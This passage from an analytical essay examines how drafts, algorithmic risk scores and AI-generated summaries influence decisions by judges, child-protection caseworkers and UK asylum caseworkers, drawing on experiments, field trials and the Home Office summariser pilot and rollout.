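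Both experiments suggest that reviewers may not be able to tell what influenced a decision by reading the reasons for it. In the first, sympathy changed outcomes but did not appear in the reasons. A manager put off by the phrase "does not want strangers in the house" would probably still write about eligible needs.

### People who draft for a decider

Long before AI, officials based decisions on documents that other people had written for them. In many American criminal courts, a probation officer investigates a convicted person's background and writes a pre-sentence report for the judge, often with a recommended sentence. The report serves much the same purpose as a social worker's memo to a funding panel.

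Judges usually follow the recommendations in probation officers' reports. An analysis of real sentences by Ebbesen and Konečni (1981), which Rachlinski and colleagues cite, found that judges and probation officers agreed in over 80% of cases. Rachlinski and colleagues read this as a sign that the recommendations act as anchors. They may be right, but agreement alone is weak evidence of anchoring.

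Suppose that in 75 of 100 cases the right sentence is obvious to anyone who knows the court, so the probation officer and the judge choose it independently. If each tosses a coin to choose between the same two sentences in the other 25 cases, they will agree on about 12 or 13 of those. They will then agree in about 87% of all cases, even though the officer's report had no effect on the judge.

Judges can also influence the recommendations and drafts they receive. A probation officer who has written for the same judge for years knows what that judge will accept and may recommend it. Law clerks, the young lawyers who assist American judges, often draft opinions after the judge has told them who wins, so a judge who signs the draft unchanged may only be confirming her own decision.

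Advocates General at the EU's Court of Justice are more independent than law clerks because they don't take instructions from the judges. They publish a reasoned opinion on how the Court should decide a case, which the judges read before they deliberate but need not follow. The Court may still agree with an opinion without having been influenced by it, because both the judges and the Advocate General read the same submissions and earlier judgments, and a strong legal argument may persuade them separately. If the Court follows nine opinions out of ten, we can't tell from that how many of the nine cases it would have decided differently without them.

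To separate influence from agreement, a researcher needs drafts that differ for reasons unrelated to the case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found such differences in Maryland, where court staff use a worksheet to calculate the recommended sentence and sometimes make arithmetic errors. As a result, two similar offenders can get different recommendations. According to Rachlinski and colleagues, the mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences. This is better evidence of influence than the 80% figure, because a judge who had worked out the sentence alone would have had no reason to follow someone else's error.

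Complicated cases may produce more worksheet errors and may also get unusual sentences for other reasons. Comparing errors that raised the recommendation with errors that lowered it helps address this problem. The worksheet gives an official numerical recommendation that judges must consider, so the result provides little evidence about how they respond to a probation officer's description of the offender's childhood.

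If a council assigns cases to social workers by rota, so that nobody picks their own, it has one way to measure the influence of its memos. It can check whether the panel gives more hours to the clients of social workers who tend to write more worried memos. The clients should be alike on average, so a consistent difference in hours would come from the social workers. That difference could come from what they told the family or how they ran the visit, as well as from the memo.

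Alternatively, managers could write down a provisional number of hours from the raw notes before they open the memo. The council could then see how much their final figures changed. But people who have committed to a figure may stick to it, so this method may understate how much a memo influences managers who read it first. It would also take time that busy managers don't have.

The cleanest test is to give different managers different versions of a memo about the same fictional person, as the conference experiments do with judges. The versions can differ by a single sentence, such as "needs appear to be met". AI makes them easy to produce, but managers may read the file less carefully because no real person's care depends on the decision, or more carefully because they know they are being observed.

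### From judges to caseworkers

The research on judges applies best to casework decisions that produce a number, such as weekly hours of care, disability benefit points or the size of a repayment. An official who sees a suggested figure first will probably choose a number closer to it. A fixed range of possible answers, as with benefit points, doesn't seem to prevent this. Bystranowski and colleagues expected weaker anchoring where participants had a limited scale, such as a statutory range of sentences, but found no consistent difference.

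An asylum decision is mostly a yes or a no, so there is no figure to anchor on. A number elsewhere in the file could still matter, depending on how anchoring works, which psychologists disagree about. One explanation is that a suggested number makes people search their memory for facts that fit it. If so, a draft plan of ten hours might make a manager think of the neighbour and the stair rail more readily than the untaken tablets. That would affect the manager's whole assessment of the woman, including whether she qualifies for help at all.

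The rival explanation is that anchors only distort how people translate a judgement into numbers. In one experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight. Their estimates of the giraffe's height didn't change, so they hadn't started to imagine a smaller giraffe. Similarly, some research on damages found that a higher demand raised the award without changing people's view of how badly the plaintiff was hurt. On this explanation, the manager would see the woman's needs correctly and still write down too few hours. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

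The larger gap in this evidence concerns prose. A summary that leaves out the daughter's new job changes what the manager knows, but none of these experiments removes a relevant fact to see whether a judge notices. The surcharge and salary cases change the wording of a sentence or two, and the sympathy experiments change background facts in a long file. They show that wording can matter to trained people, sometimes a great deal, but they can't be used to estimate the effect of an ordinary summary.

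Most of the cases were also very short, and half a page gives a reader little information to weigh against an anchor. Longer written cases showed a weaker effect in studies that compared a number with no number, but length made hardly any difference in studies that compared a high number with a low one. Bystranowski and colleagues counted anything over 1,000 words as long, whereas an asylum file can run to hundreds of pages. A longer file also does not help a manager who reads only the memo.

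Real decisions have safeguards that a questionnaire lacks, which can be used to support the low-risk view. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments, Engel (2022) asks how much it matters that judges decide for other people, weigh contested evidence and work under procedural rules that the parties can use. Caseworkers also decide for other people on contested evidence, but few have two lawyers in the room challenging each other's accounts, which is probably the best protection against a one-sided text.

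A duty to give reasons might also help, since an official who has to justify eleven hours may think harder about the figure. Rachlinski and colleagues cite one study in which having to explain a choice reduced anchoring, and one of their own in which it made no difference to administrative law judges. Evidence on algorithmic risk scores gives the low-risk view more support. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) found that the scores have had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions.

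Removing the suggested figure from a draft would not remove every anchor. Rachlinski and colleagues had judges sentence two offenders and found that the sentences depended on which offender came first. A manager with no draft plan may still have the previous client's hours in mind, and unlike a figure in a draft, that number won't be in the file.

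## How far officials follow algorithmic aids in welfare and child protection

The judges in those experiments mostly decided invented cases. In child protection, caseworkers have used computer-generated risk scores on real families since 2016, and several research teams have compared their decisions with and without a score. The scoring tools are decision aids rather than drafting assistance, because each score is an explicit judgement about a family. The studies are still useful evidence of what officials do with a machine's output when they are free to reject it.

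### Following, ignoring and choosing

Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old boy keeps arriving at school hungry. A hotline worker must decide whether to send an investigator. She leans one way but isn't certain, and then a computer rates the boy's risk as high or low.

Automation bias means following a tool's rating against the available evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) separates errors of omission, such as leaving a child where they are because the tool raised no alarm, from errors of commission, such as investigating a family because of a false alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of discounting a tool even when it is right, often after seeing it make a mistake. Selective adherence means following the tool mainly when it fits what one already believes.

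| The tool's rating | Best response | Automation bias | Selective adherence | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and fits her leaning | follow | follows | follows | ignores |
| Right, but goes against it | follow | follows | ignores | ignores |
| Wrong, but fits her leaning | ignore | follows | follows | ignores |
| Wrong, and goes against it | ignore | follows | ignores | ignores |

An official who ignores the tool decides as she would have without it, though she will still agree with it whenever it matches her own view. When her mind is made up, her decisions look the same as those of a worker who adheres selectively. The two differ only in close cases, where a rating that fits the selective worker's leaning may settle the matter and stop her looking further. Researchers therefore can't identify any of these habits just by counting how often officials agree with a tool. They also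 need to know what each official would have decided without it.

### A faulty score in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool uses county records about a family, such as earlier reports to child protection and time in jail, to predict whether a child will be the subject of another report or go into foster care. It turns the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. The hotline worker reviews the report, makes a recommendation and then runs the tool. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the score for foster care risk is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, which only a supervisor can override.

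For more than a year, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The database often returned zeros for parts of a family's history that weren't zero. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones, using 27,575 records of children in cases where the workers had a real choice.

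Workers did not follow the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened services for more than half of the underrated families they visited in that band, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers had probably noticed real differences between the families.

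Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The drop shows that the label alone didn't determine their decisions. But the hotline investigated only about 45% of all cases, so 57% is high for wrongly flagged families. Many of these families may have been just below the threshold and worth investigating anyway. Others may have been investigated because of the flag, and the two groups can't be told apart in the data.

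The tool changed which cases workers investigated, but not the total share they investigated. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received a mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. So they took the score into account but often overruled it when it was wrong, which is neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

### The racial gap, measured twice

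*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the same county's decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every family that scores 15 or more and no others. Under that rule, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of nine points. Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors, who said they weighed the whole report and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong.

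In April 2022, shortly before the paper's publication, the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, and then supplied it. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the full analysis with this data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The main result held, with a racial gap of 17.9 points under the rule and 7.1 points with workers. In the first analysis, the tool alone had predicted what happened to children more accurately than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the second, the workers were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate, and add that workers weren't trying to predict the same things as the tool.

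The corrected figures also suggest a less flattering explanation of the headline result. Workers may have shown a smaller racial gap than the tool largely because they went on deciding much as before. They investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the tool, a gap of 7.8 points, and the gap with the tool was 7.1. The hypothetical rule would also have investigated about 59% of these children, while workers investigated about 47%, so the two gaps come from different numbers of investigations. But Cheng and colleagues had also tried other cut-offs, and the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at each of them.

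*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covered a longer period and found a bigger change. It analysed 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, nearly all about neglect. Before the tool was introduced, hotline staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards, mostly in high-risk cases, where investigation is the default. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed by about 1.7 points.

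Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution, but they used more years of data than Stapleton and colleagues and checked that the trends for Black and white families had been similar before 2016. They counted reports, whereas Stapleton and colleagues counted children. The tool probably narrowed the gap between Black and white families a little, mainly by changing the decision that applies when nobody objects.

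### A randomised trial in Colorado

The randomised trial in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoids a weakness of before-and-after studies, in which other changes at the same time can affect the results. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned each household to have a risk score available to the team or not. Households kept the same assignment if they were reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

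The tool is a fairly simple statistical model that predicts the chance of a child going into foster care within two years. It uses the family's history but not the new allegation. Someone reads the new report aloud before a team member looks up the score. Using the tool was voluntary, and workers used it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Workers with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often than workers without it. They still investigated around 30% of reports. The tool had no influence by the usual measure of whether officials follow an algorithm.

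Yet children in the group with the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injury, about 13 for every 100 children instead of 17. If the score did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large about seven times in a hundred (*p* = 0.068), so this result on its own is only suggestive. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% on that index fell by 60%, or about 20 children.

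Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index or the worst-1% test, so a sceptic can discount both somewhat. However, all six outcomes moved in the same direction, and the result held up under other ways of combining them. The researchers found no clear effect on the number of later reports or removals from home.

Seeing the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited from the group without the score, and on about 11% of those from the group with it. Children the teams did not investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score.

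The teams' written notes suggest how this happened. With the score available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with notes containing words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen, whatever its value, would have prompted teams to think harder about the past.

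If they are right, the score worked mainly by changing what people paid attention to. That is closer to framing than to advice.

### Scores that confirm and scores that don't

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what caseworkers said about a similar score, using transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 reports. Transcripts show how people argued in more detail than notes written during a meeting. A random subset of teams had access to the score. They were told to discuss the report first, look at the score and then make a final decision.

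When the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers said so and moved on to the next family. One said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite", then "you're good". The researchers never saw a caseworker question a score that matched the team's view. Caseworkers made little of scores in the middle of the scale. One who saw a 12 called it "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant.

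Teams spent a lot of time discussing scores they disagreed with, nearly all of it on what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers said that the tool put too much weight on old events or on alcohol, or that it didn't account for a family already having a social worker. Many of these objections were sound, because the tool ignored the new report. But nobody raised the same objections when the score was convenient. Only two teams changed a decision because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to reopen the question of whether a child's cuts could have come from scratching.

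Eiermann and colleagues found no association between the score and the decision across all the reports. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their habits may have changed later. Still, their discussions showed selective adherence, as they stopped discussing a report when the score confirmed their view and rarely reopened the discussion when it contradicted them.

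Experiments in the Netherlands had similar results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to make a decision about another person and gave them advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 participants repeated that result. In the second experiment, participants also followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, and this effect was similar for algorithmic and human advice.

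The stereotype effect disappeared in the third experiment, which used 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact, and the civil servants may differ from the public in other ways.

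These experiments test whether people defer to a machine more than to a human, so they don't show that people resist advice. If people accepted flawed memos from colleagues and from software equally often, the experiments would show no difference.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just Like I Thought"*, tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends what to do. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition. Adding an explanation made no difference to their trust. This is a problem for any tool meant to correct officers' mistakes, because its corrections will go against their intuition.

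Selective adherence can also widen inequalities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Hotline workers in Allegheny departed from their tool in the opposite direction. Letting officials override a tool helps the people they assess only if the officials use good judgment when they do so.

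### Polish job centres

Job centre staff in Poland rarely changed the profiles that a computer gave unemployed people. From 2014, staff had to interview each person and enter the answers in the computer, which assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people in the third had very few options. Staff were allowed to change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon, found that they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. The group attributed this to lack of time, fear of what managers would think and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the system in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year.

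An override rate below one in a hundred may reflect automation bias on a huge scale, but as with American judges who follow probation officers' recommendations, agreement alone doesn't prove influence. Staff also recorded the answers that went into the computer, so a clerk who thought somebody belonged in the second profile could lean towards answers that produced it, much as English social workers found ways round their own forms. The override rate would not include such cases.

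### Why the results differ

The Polish clerk and the Colorado team worked under very different conditions. Teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on an average report, and in Grimon and Mills's county about five people looked at each one. De-Arteaga and colleagues list time pressure and complicated tasks among the causes of over-reliance on a machine in earlier research, much of it on pilots. Yet the Colorado trial found the greatest benefit in the most complicated cases. Complexity may lead someone who is alone and rushed to rely too much on a machine, but it may also make a second source useful to a group with time to talk.

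Rules about overriding matter at least as much. In Allegheny, supervisors must document their reasons for rejecting a mandatory flag but not for accepting one. They still rejected 21% of these flags according to Cheng and colleagues, while figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues, with different exclusions and dates, imply 34%. But the county's largest changes came in flagged cases. Workers in the Colorado trial faced no professional consequences for disregarding the score, and their rate of investigating high-scoring families didn't change. Even without a formal rule, one team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score".

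Psychologists have found that holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias, but the effect depends on what they have to justify. An official who has to justify the decision itself has a reason to check the evidence, but one who has to explain only her disagreements with the algorithm can avoid paperwork by agreeing with it.

How far officials follow a score also depends on what else they can see. De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's workers caught so many errors because they could open the original records and had learned the job without a score. The workers also knew the allegation, which the score left out, so they could compare the score with their own view of the family. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have helped workers spot the zeros in a family's history, but De-Arteaga and colleagues also raise the possibility that workers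 would have trusted the condensed data and stopped looking at the original records.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions tracked the algorithm's score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. The newer workers may be deferring to the score, or they may be making better use of it. Either way, the hotline's overall response to the same software will change as experienced staff leave.

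Officials' responses to a score can also change as they use it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, only the morning meetings could display the score. From about 130,000 records, the researchers estimate that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. It had no such effect on higher-risk families, and the effects shrank after the first months. The researchers don't know which meetings took place in the morning before the tool was introduced, so they can't directly check whether morning and afternoon teams had been following similar trends. Vaithianathan also develops tools of this kind, though the modest results do little to promote them.

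Most trials aren't built to detect such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the effect of repeated use. They split the total effect of a tool at any given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

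The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses the tool. The habituation effect is the further change from having used it on every earlier case. Suppose a tool prevents five mistakes per hundred cases in a caseworker's first week, but after a year she trusts it so much that she makes seven new ones. The total effect is then two extra mistakes per hundred cases, although a one-week pilot would have looked successful. Wang and Baiocchi add a skilling effect, the change in her decisions if the agency takes the tool away after long use.

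Their argument is also relevant to the Colorado trial. It randomised households, so the same workers handled families with and without a score, and using the score may have changed how they thought about the families without one. Wang and Baiocchi show that such designs can give biased results when this happens. Grimon and Mills checked for it and found similar benefits in the first three quarters of the trial, then none in the last. They attribute the missing benefit to the shorter time left for hospital visits to show up, which would reduce any measured effect. Given the fading in the other county, a longer follow-up would be useful.

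### When influence improves the decision

When an algorithmic score changes an official's decision, the decision may improve. Critics of the low-risk view can easily slide from claiming that AI changes decisions to claiming that it makes them worse, which the evidence on scores doesn't support. In the Colorado trial, fewer children ended up in hospital. In Allegheny, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 18% to 21% after the tool arrived, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that both missed cases and needless investigations became less common for Black and white families alike. Caseworkers' unaided decisions are also not a neutral baseline. Colorado teams without the score were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other children with similar scores, and the difference largely vanished when teams could see the score. That comparison includes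 only 170 Black children, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule that investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, it did no better than the teams that had the score, and it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. So both the score and human discretion were useful in this trial.

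General-purpose AI may also judge cases well. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2025) compared ChatGPT with 581 child and family social workers on 12 real referrals with the names removed. Both answered questions about what would happen next, and the researchers marked the answers with Brier scores, which are the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, an estimated 80% chance of another referral scores 0.04 if there is one and 0.64 if there isn't.

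ChatGPT's forecasts beat the average social worker's on 11 of the 12 referrals, but the sample was very small and the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, ChatGPT was at least competitive at forecasting from a written referral, and newer models may well be better.

The study compared ChatGPT with social workers who were not using it. Whether its forecasts would improve their decisions depends on how they would respond to them. If they behaved like the teams in Douglas County, they would welcome the forecasts that agreed with them and explain away the rest, and a more accurate tool would change very little. The test also suited software because all the relevant information was in the text, whereas a social worker on a home visit can also notice how the kitchen smells and how a boy looks at his father.

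A good AI summary might help a benefits officer as the score helped the Colorado teams. It could save her an hour of searching and leave her more time to think about what matters. But it took a trial linked to hospital records to show that the score helped, and the benefit of AI summaries would need testing too.

### From a score to a paragraph

Some of what protected families from bad scores won't carry over to summaries. In Allegheny and in both Colorado counties that kept a close record of the process, workers reviewed the report before they saw the score. The Disclosure and Barring Service's tool adds its summary when a caseworker first opens the case, so she may read the software's account before forming her own. The scores also left out the latest allegation, which gave workers separate information to weigh against them. A summary covers the same evidence the caseworker would otherwise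 read, so she can check it only if she chooses to go back to that evidence.

An AI-drafted summary is in effect the condensed version of the data that worried De-Arteaga and colleagues. The workers they studied recognised wrong scores partly because a score is useless without the case file. A written summary, such as a paragraph about a boy who comes to school hungry, reads like the file itself, so workers may be less likely to notice its errors.

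Scores are also easier to audit than AI-written summaries. If a supervisor decides not to investigate a case that scored 18, the record shows the score, the decision and the reasons. After the fault in the Allegheny tool came to light, researchers could recalculate the scores and list the cases where the displayed score had been wrong. A summary has no correct value to recalculate, and a caseworker changes a few words and pastes it in rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. An agency could keep the first draft and compare it with her final version, but that would show only the things she noticed, not what she would have decided after reading the original documents.

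Selective adherence, or following an aid only when it fits what one already believes, is hard to detect in AI-drafted summaries because a caseworker can keep or delete a phrase without overriding anything. When a score of 19 contradicted a team's judgment in Douglas County, the disagreement was obvious and people argued about it aloud. But if a summary includes the phrase "engaged well" about a mother, a caseworker who already likes her may not notice it, and one who doesn't can delete it.

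An auditor who compared scores with decisions in the Colorado trial would have seen no sign that the tool mattered. Grimon and Mills could detect its influence because they had a randomly chosen group of families whose teams never saw a score. To learn the same about AI summaries, an agency would have to withhold them from some cases at random and compare the outcomes. Few agencies will want to do that with software they bought to save time. Later researchers would also have little evidence to study where the supplier deletes the summaries within months, as in Newcastle.

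## Whether checking a draft removes its influence

Agencies usually answer objections to drafting assistance by saying that an official checks every draft and takes responsibility for it. An official who has time to look for false sentences can remove them, but removing the draft's framing of the case takes longer and requires a different kind of work.

### Correcting an error and undoing a frame

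Suppose the draft note about the 81-year-old woman says her daughter visits every day. The social worker reads that, searches the transcript for "daughter", finds "twice a week" and corrects the note. Checking removes this error because the wrong sentence gave the social worker something to search for.

Now suppose the social worker has the accurate but cheerful draft that starts with the woman managing fine and omits the daughter's new job. To undo its framing, she has to read the whole transcript and hospital letter, because she has no specific claim to look up. She then has to notice what the draft lacks and work out which of the missing facts matter. The new job matters only because the daughter does the bathing, so the social worker has to understand the whole care arrangement to see that. Finally, she has to weigh the case as though she had never read that the woman was managing.

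Few people can disregard what they have read at will. The American judges who learned of a settlement demand knew they had to ignore it, but their awards still moved towards it. It is also easy to mistake a partial correction for a complete one. The social worker might add the daughter's job at the end but leave "managing fine" at the top, and a manager in a hurry might read only the top.

A reviewer can check a draft for errors by tracing its sentences to their source, but to find omissions she has to read the source as well as the draft. When the draft is a note of a home visit, the software still saves the typing. But a summary of a long document is supposed to save the reading, so a reviewer who does the full check gains little except a better idea of where to start, which came from the summary.

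### The asylum pilot

In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a summariser on real asylum claims. The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, uses a large language model to condense an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document for the caseworker who decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials in the same two units. Sixty caseworkers had the tool in the first trial and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each. Across both trials, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

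Technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw any. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The caseworkers therefore tested a better set of summaries than the model had produced, and the evaluation's other findings cover only that set.

Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. They logged their own times, and the Home Office chose the two units because they were available, so they may not be typical.

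Illingworth points out that the minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That is a little too strong. Someone who already knows that a claim is based on a family feud can read quickly through the questions about the journey, and caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim. But they most likely saved the time by spending less of it on passages that the summary hadn't mentioned.

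The survey figures come from only 26 caseworkers, who replied after the first trial. The Home Office set aside the six replies from the second. It reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people. Its other percentages work out to 20 people who said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 17 who wanted to go on using it, but only 11 who thought it gave the right amount of information. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) repeats a figure from the news site Context, that one in two testers reported getting wrong information from the summaries. Both this and the 23% could be right, since a user can find a mistake in one summary and still trust the rest.

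The evaluators looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. They also concluded that it had no potential to, "as it does not replace any stage in the process". But a caseworker who reads the summary before the transcript may look for different things in the transcript. People also don't reliably notice such effects in themselves. In the war crimes experiment with federal judges, the defendant's character changed rulings, but no judge mentioned it.

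Quality checkers also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and found a similar proportion sound. When they rejected a decision, their reasons never concerned the tool. This gives some reassurance about gross mistakes. But where the law leaves room for judgement, a checker might accept either a refusal or a grant on the same file. In those cases, a summary that swayed the caseworker from one to the other would not change the pass rate.

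The pilot was also too small to detect a modest shift in outcomes. If half of all claims succeeded, the success rates of the 334-case and 95-case groups would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality, an even smaller group, and acknowledged that it had too few cases to test fully for other characteristics.

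### When live use began, and what staff must read

Sources disagree about when the tool went live, mostly because the date slipped. Parallel Parliament is a website that reprints parliamentary answers. Its *Asylum* (2025) has the minister Alex Norris planning a full rollout in the new year. In *Asylum* (2026), from the same site, Norris said on 20 April 2026 that both of the Home Office's asylum tools were "in use", but added that the summariser had "not yet been rolled out operationally". "In use" may have covered testing. Another answer on the site that day gave April as the due date. Norris's answer of 28 April, also on the site, confirms that the tool became operational on 27 April 2026.

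In that last answer, Norris wrote that caseworkers "are required to read all evidence and case notes" before deciding a claim. Quality checkers ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support. Neither rule requires anyone to compare the summary with the transcript, and Illingworth reports that the mandatory quality check does not cover the summary itself. A caseworker who reads all 50 pages with the summary's version of events already in mind has still followed both rules. A legal opinion covered by the Electronic Immigration Network stresses that the software gives the caseworker new text to consider, whereas an index would only organise the existing material.

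The MP had asked specifically how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, which specialists had done in the pilot. Norris described quality checks on interviews and decisions, and a planned feedback system, but no screening of summaries before caseworkers use them.

The Home Office defends its AI summariser by saying that it can't decide an asylum claim. In October 2026 a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This is a fair description of the software, since the summariser is meant to condense an interview, not propose an outcome. It may also help, because a tired caseworker who opens a long transcript weeks after the interview doesn't read it neutrally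 either, and may give most of her attention to whatever she happens to remember.

But the word "cannot" covers two claims. The software can't issue a decision. However, the evaluation describes no mechanism that would stop a caseworker from issuing one after reading only the summary. The safeguard is a rule about reading, and a decision letter won't show how closely the caseworker read.

### What specialists found after the rollout

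Home Office specialists continued to check a sample of live summaries. Of the 203 they checked between April and July 2026, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. They rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports both failure rates, which Open Rights Group considers significantly worse than the pilot's 9%.

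The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the two tests differ. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information alone. In live use, according to the disclosures that Illingworth describes, a summary fails if specialists don't find it useful for orienting themselves in the case, or if they score it two or lower for factual consistency. They also score it for relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail it. So a summary that omits a detention the applicant mentioned once might pass the live test, although the pilot specialists could have removed it. The live test might also fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful. The sample does suggest that errors were still a problem by the summer.

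Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the 70,000 cases the Home Office processed from April to July. The tool went live only on 27 April, so three months is a fairer period, and the share is nearer 0.4%. The 203 summaries they checked are enough to estimate a failure rate to within about six percentage points either way, if the specialists picked them at random. But the checks stop almost no faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, who receive more than 99% of summaries without a specialist having looked at them.

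Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which according to Illingworth received seven reports in four months. If every case had a summary and 9% were flawed, caseworkers would have received well over 4,000 flawed ones in that time. Some presumably noticed the mistake and worked from the transcript. Others may have missed it or stopped opening the summaries, and we can't tell from seven reports how common each of these was.

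The time saved hasn't shown up in the national figures either. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect these numbers, so the figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector, who last year found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "varied", is considering whether to investigate.

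### A sum that works for errors

Suppose an agency produces 1,000 summaries, 9% of them have a flaw, and reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. Ninety summaries are flawed, reviewers catch 72, and 18 go into the file. In general:

flaws left = summaries × share flawed × (1 − share caught)

The table applies this to the pilot's failure rate and the two live failure rates, for a good reviewer and a hurried one. The share of failures each reviewer catches is invented.

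| Share of summaries flawed | Flawed per 1,000 | Left if reviewers catch 80% | Left if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (pilot) | 90 | 18 | 45 |
| 15% (live, after second look) | 150 | 30 | 75 |
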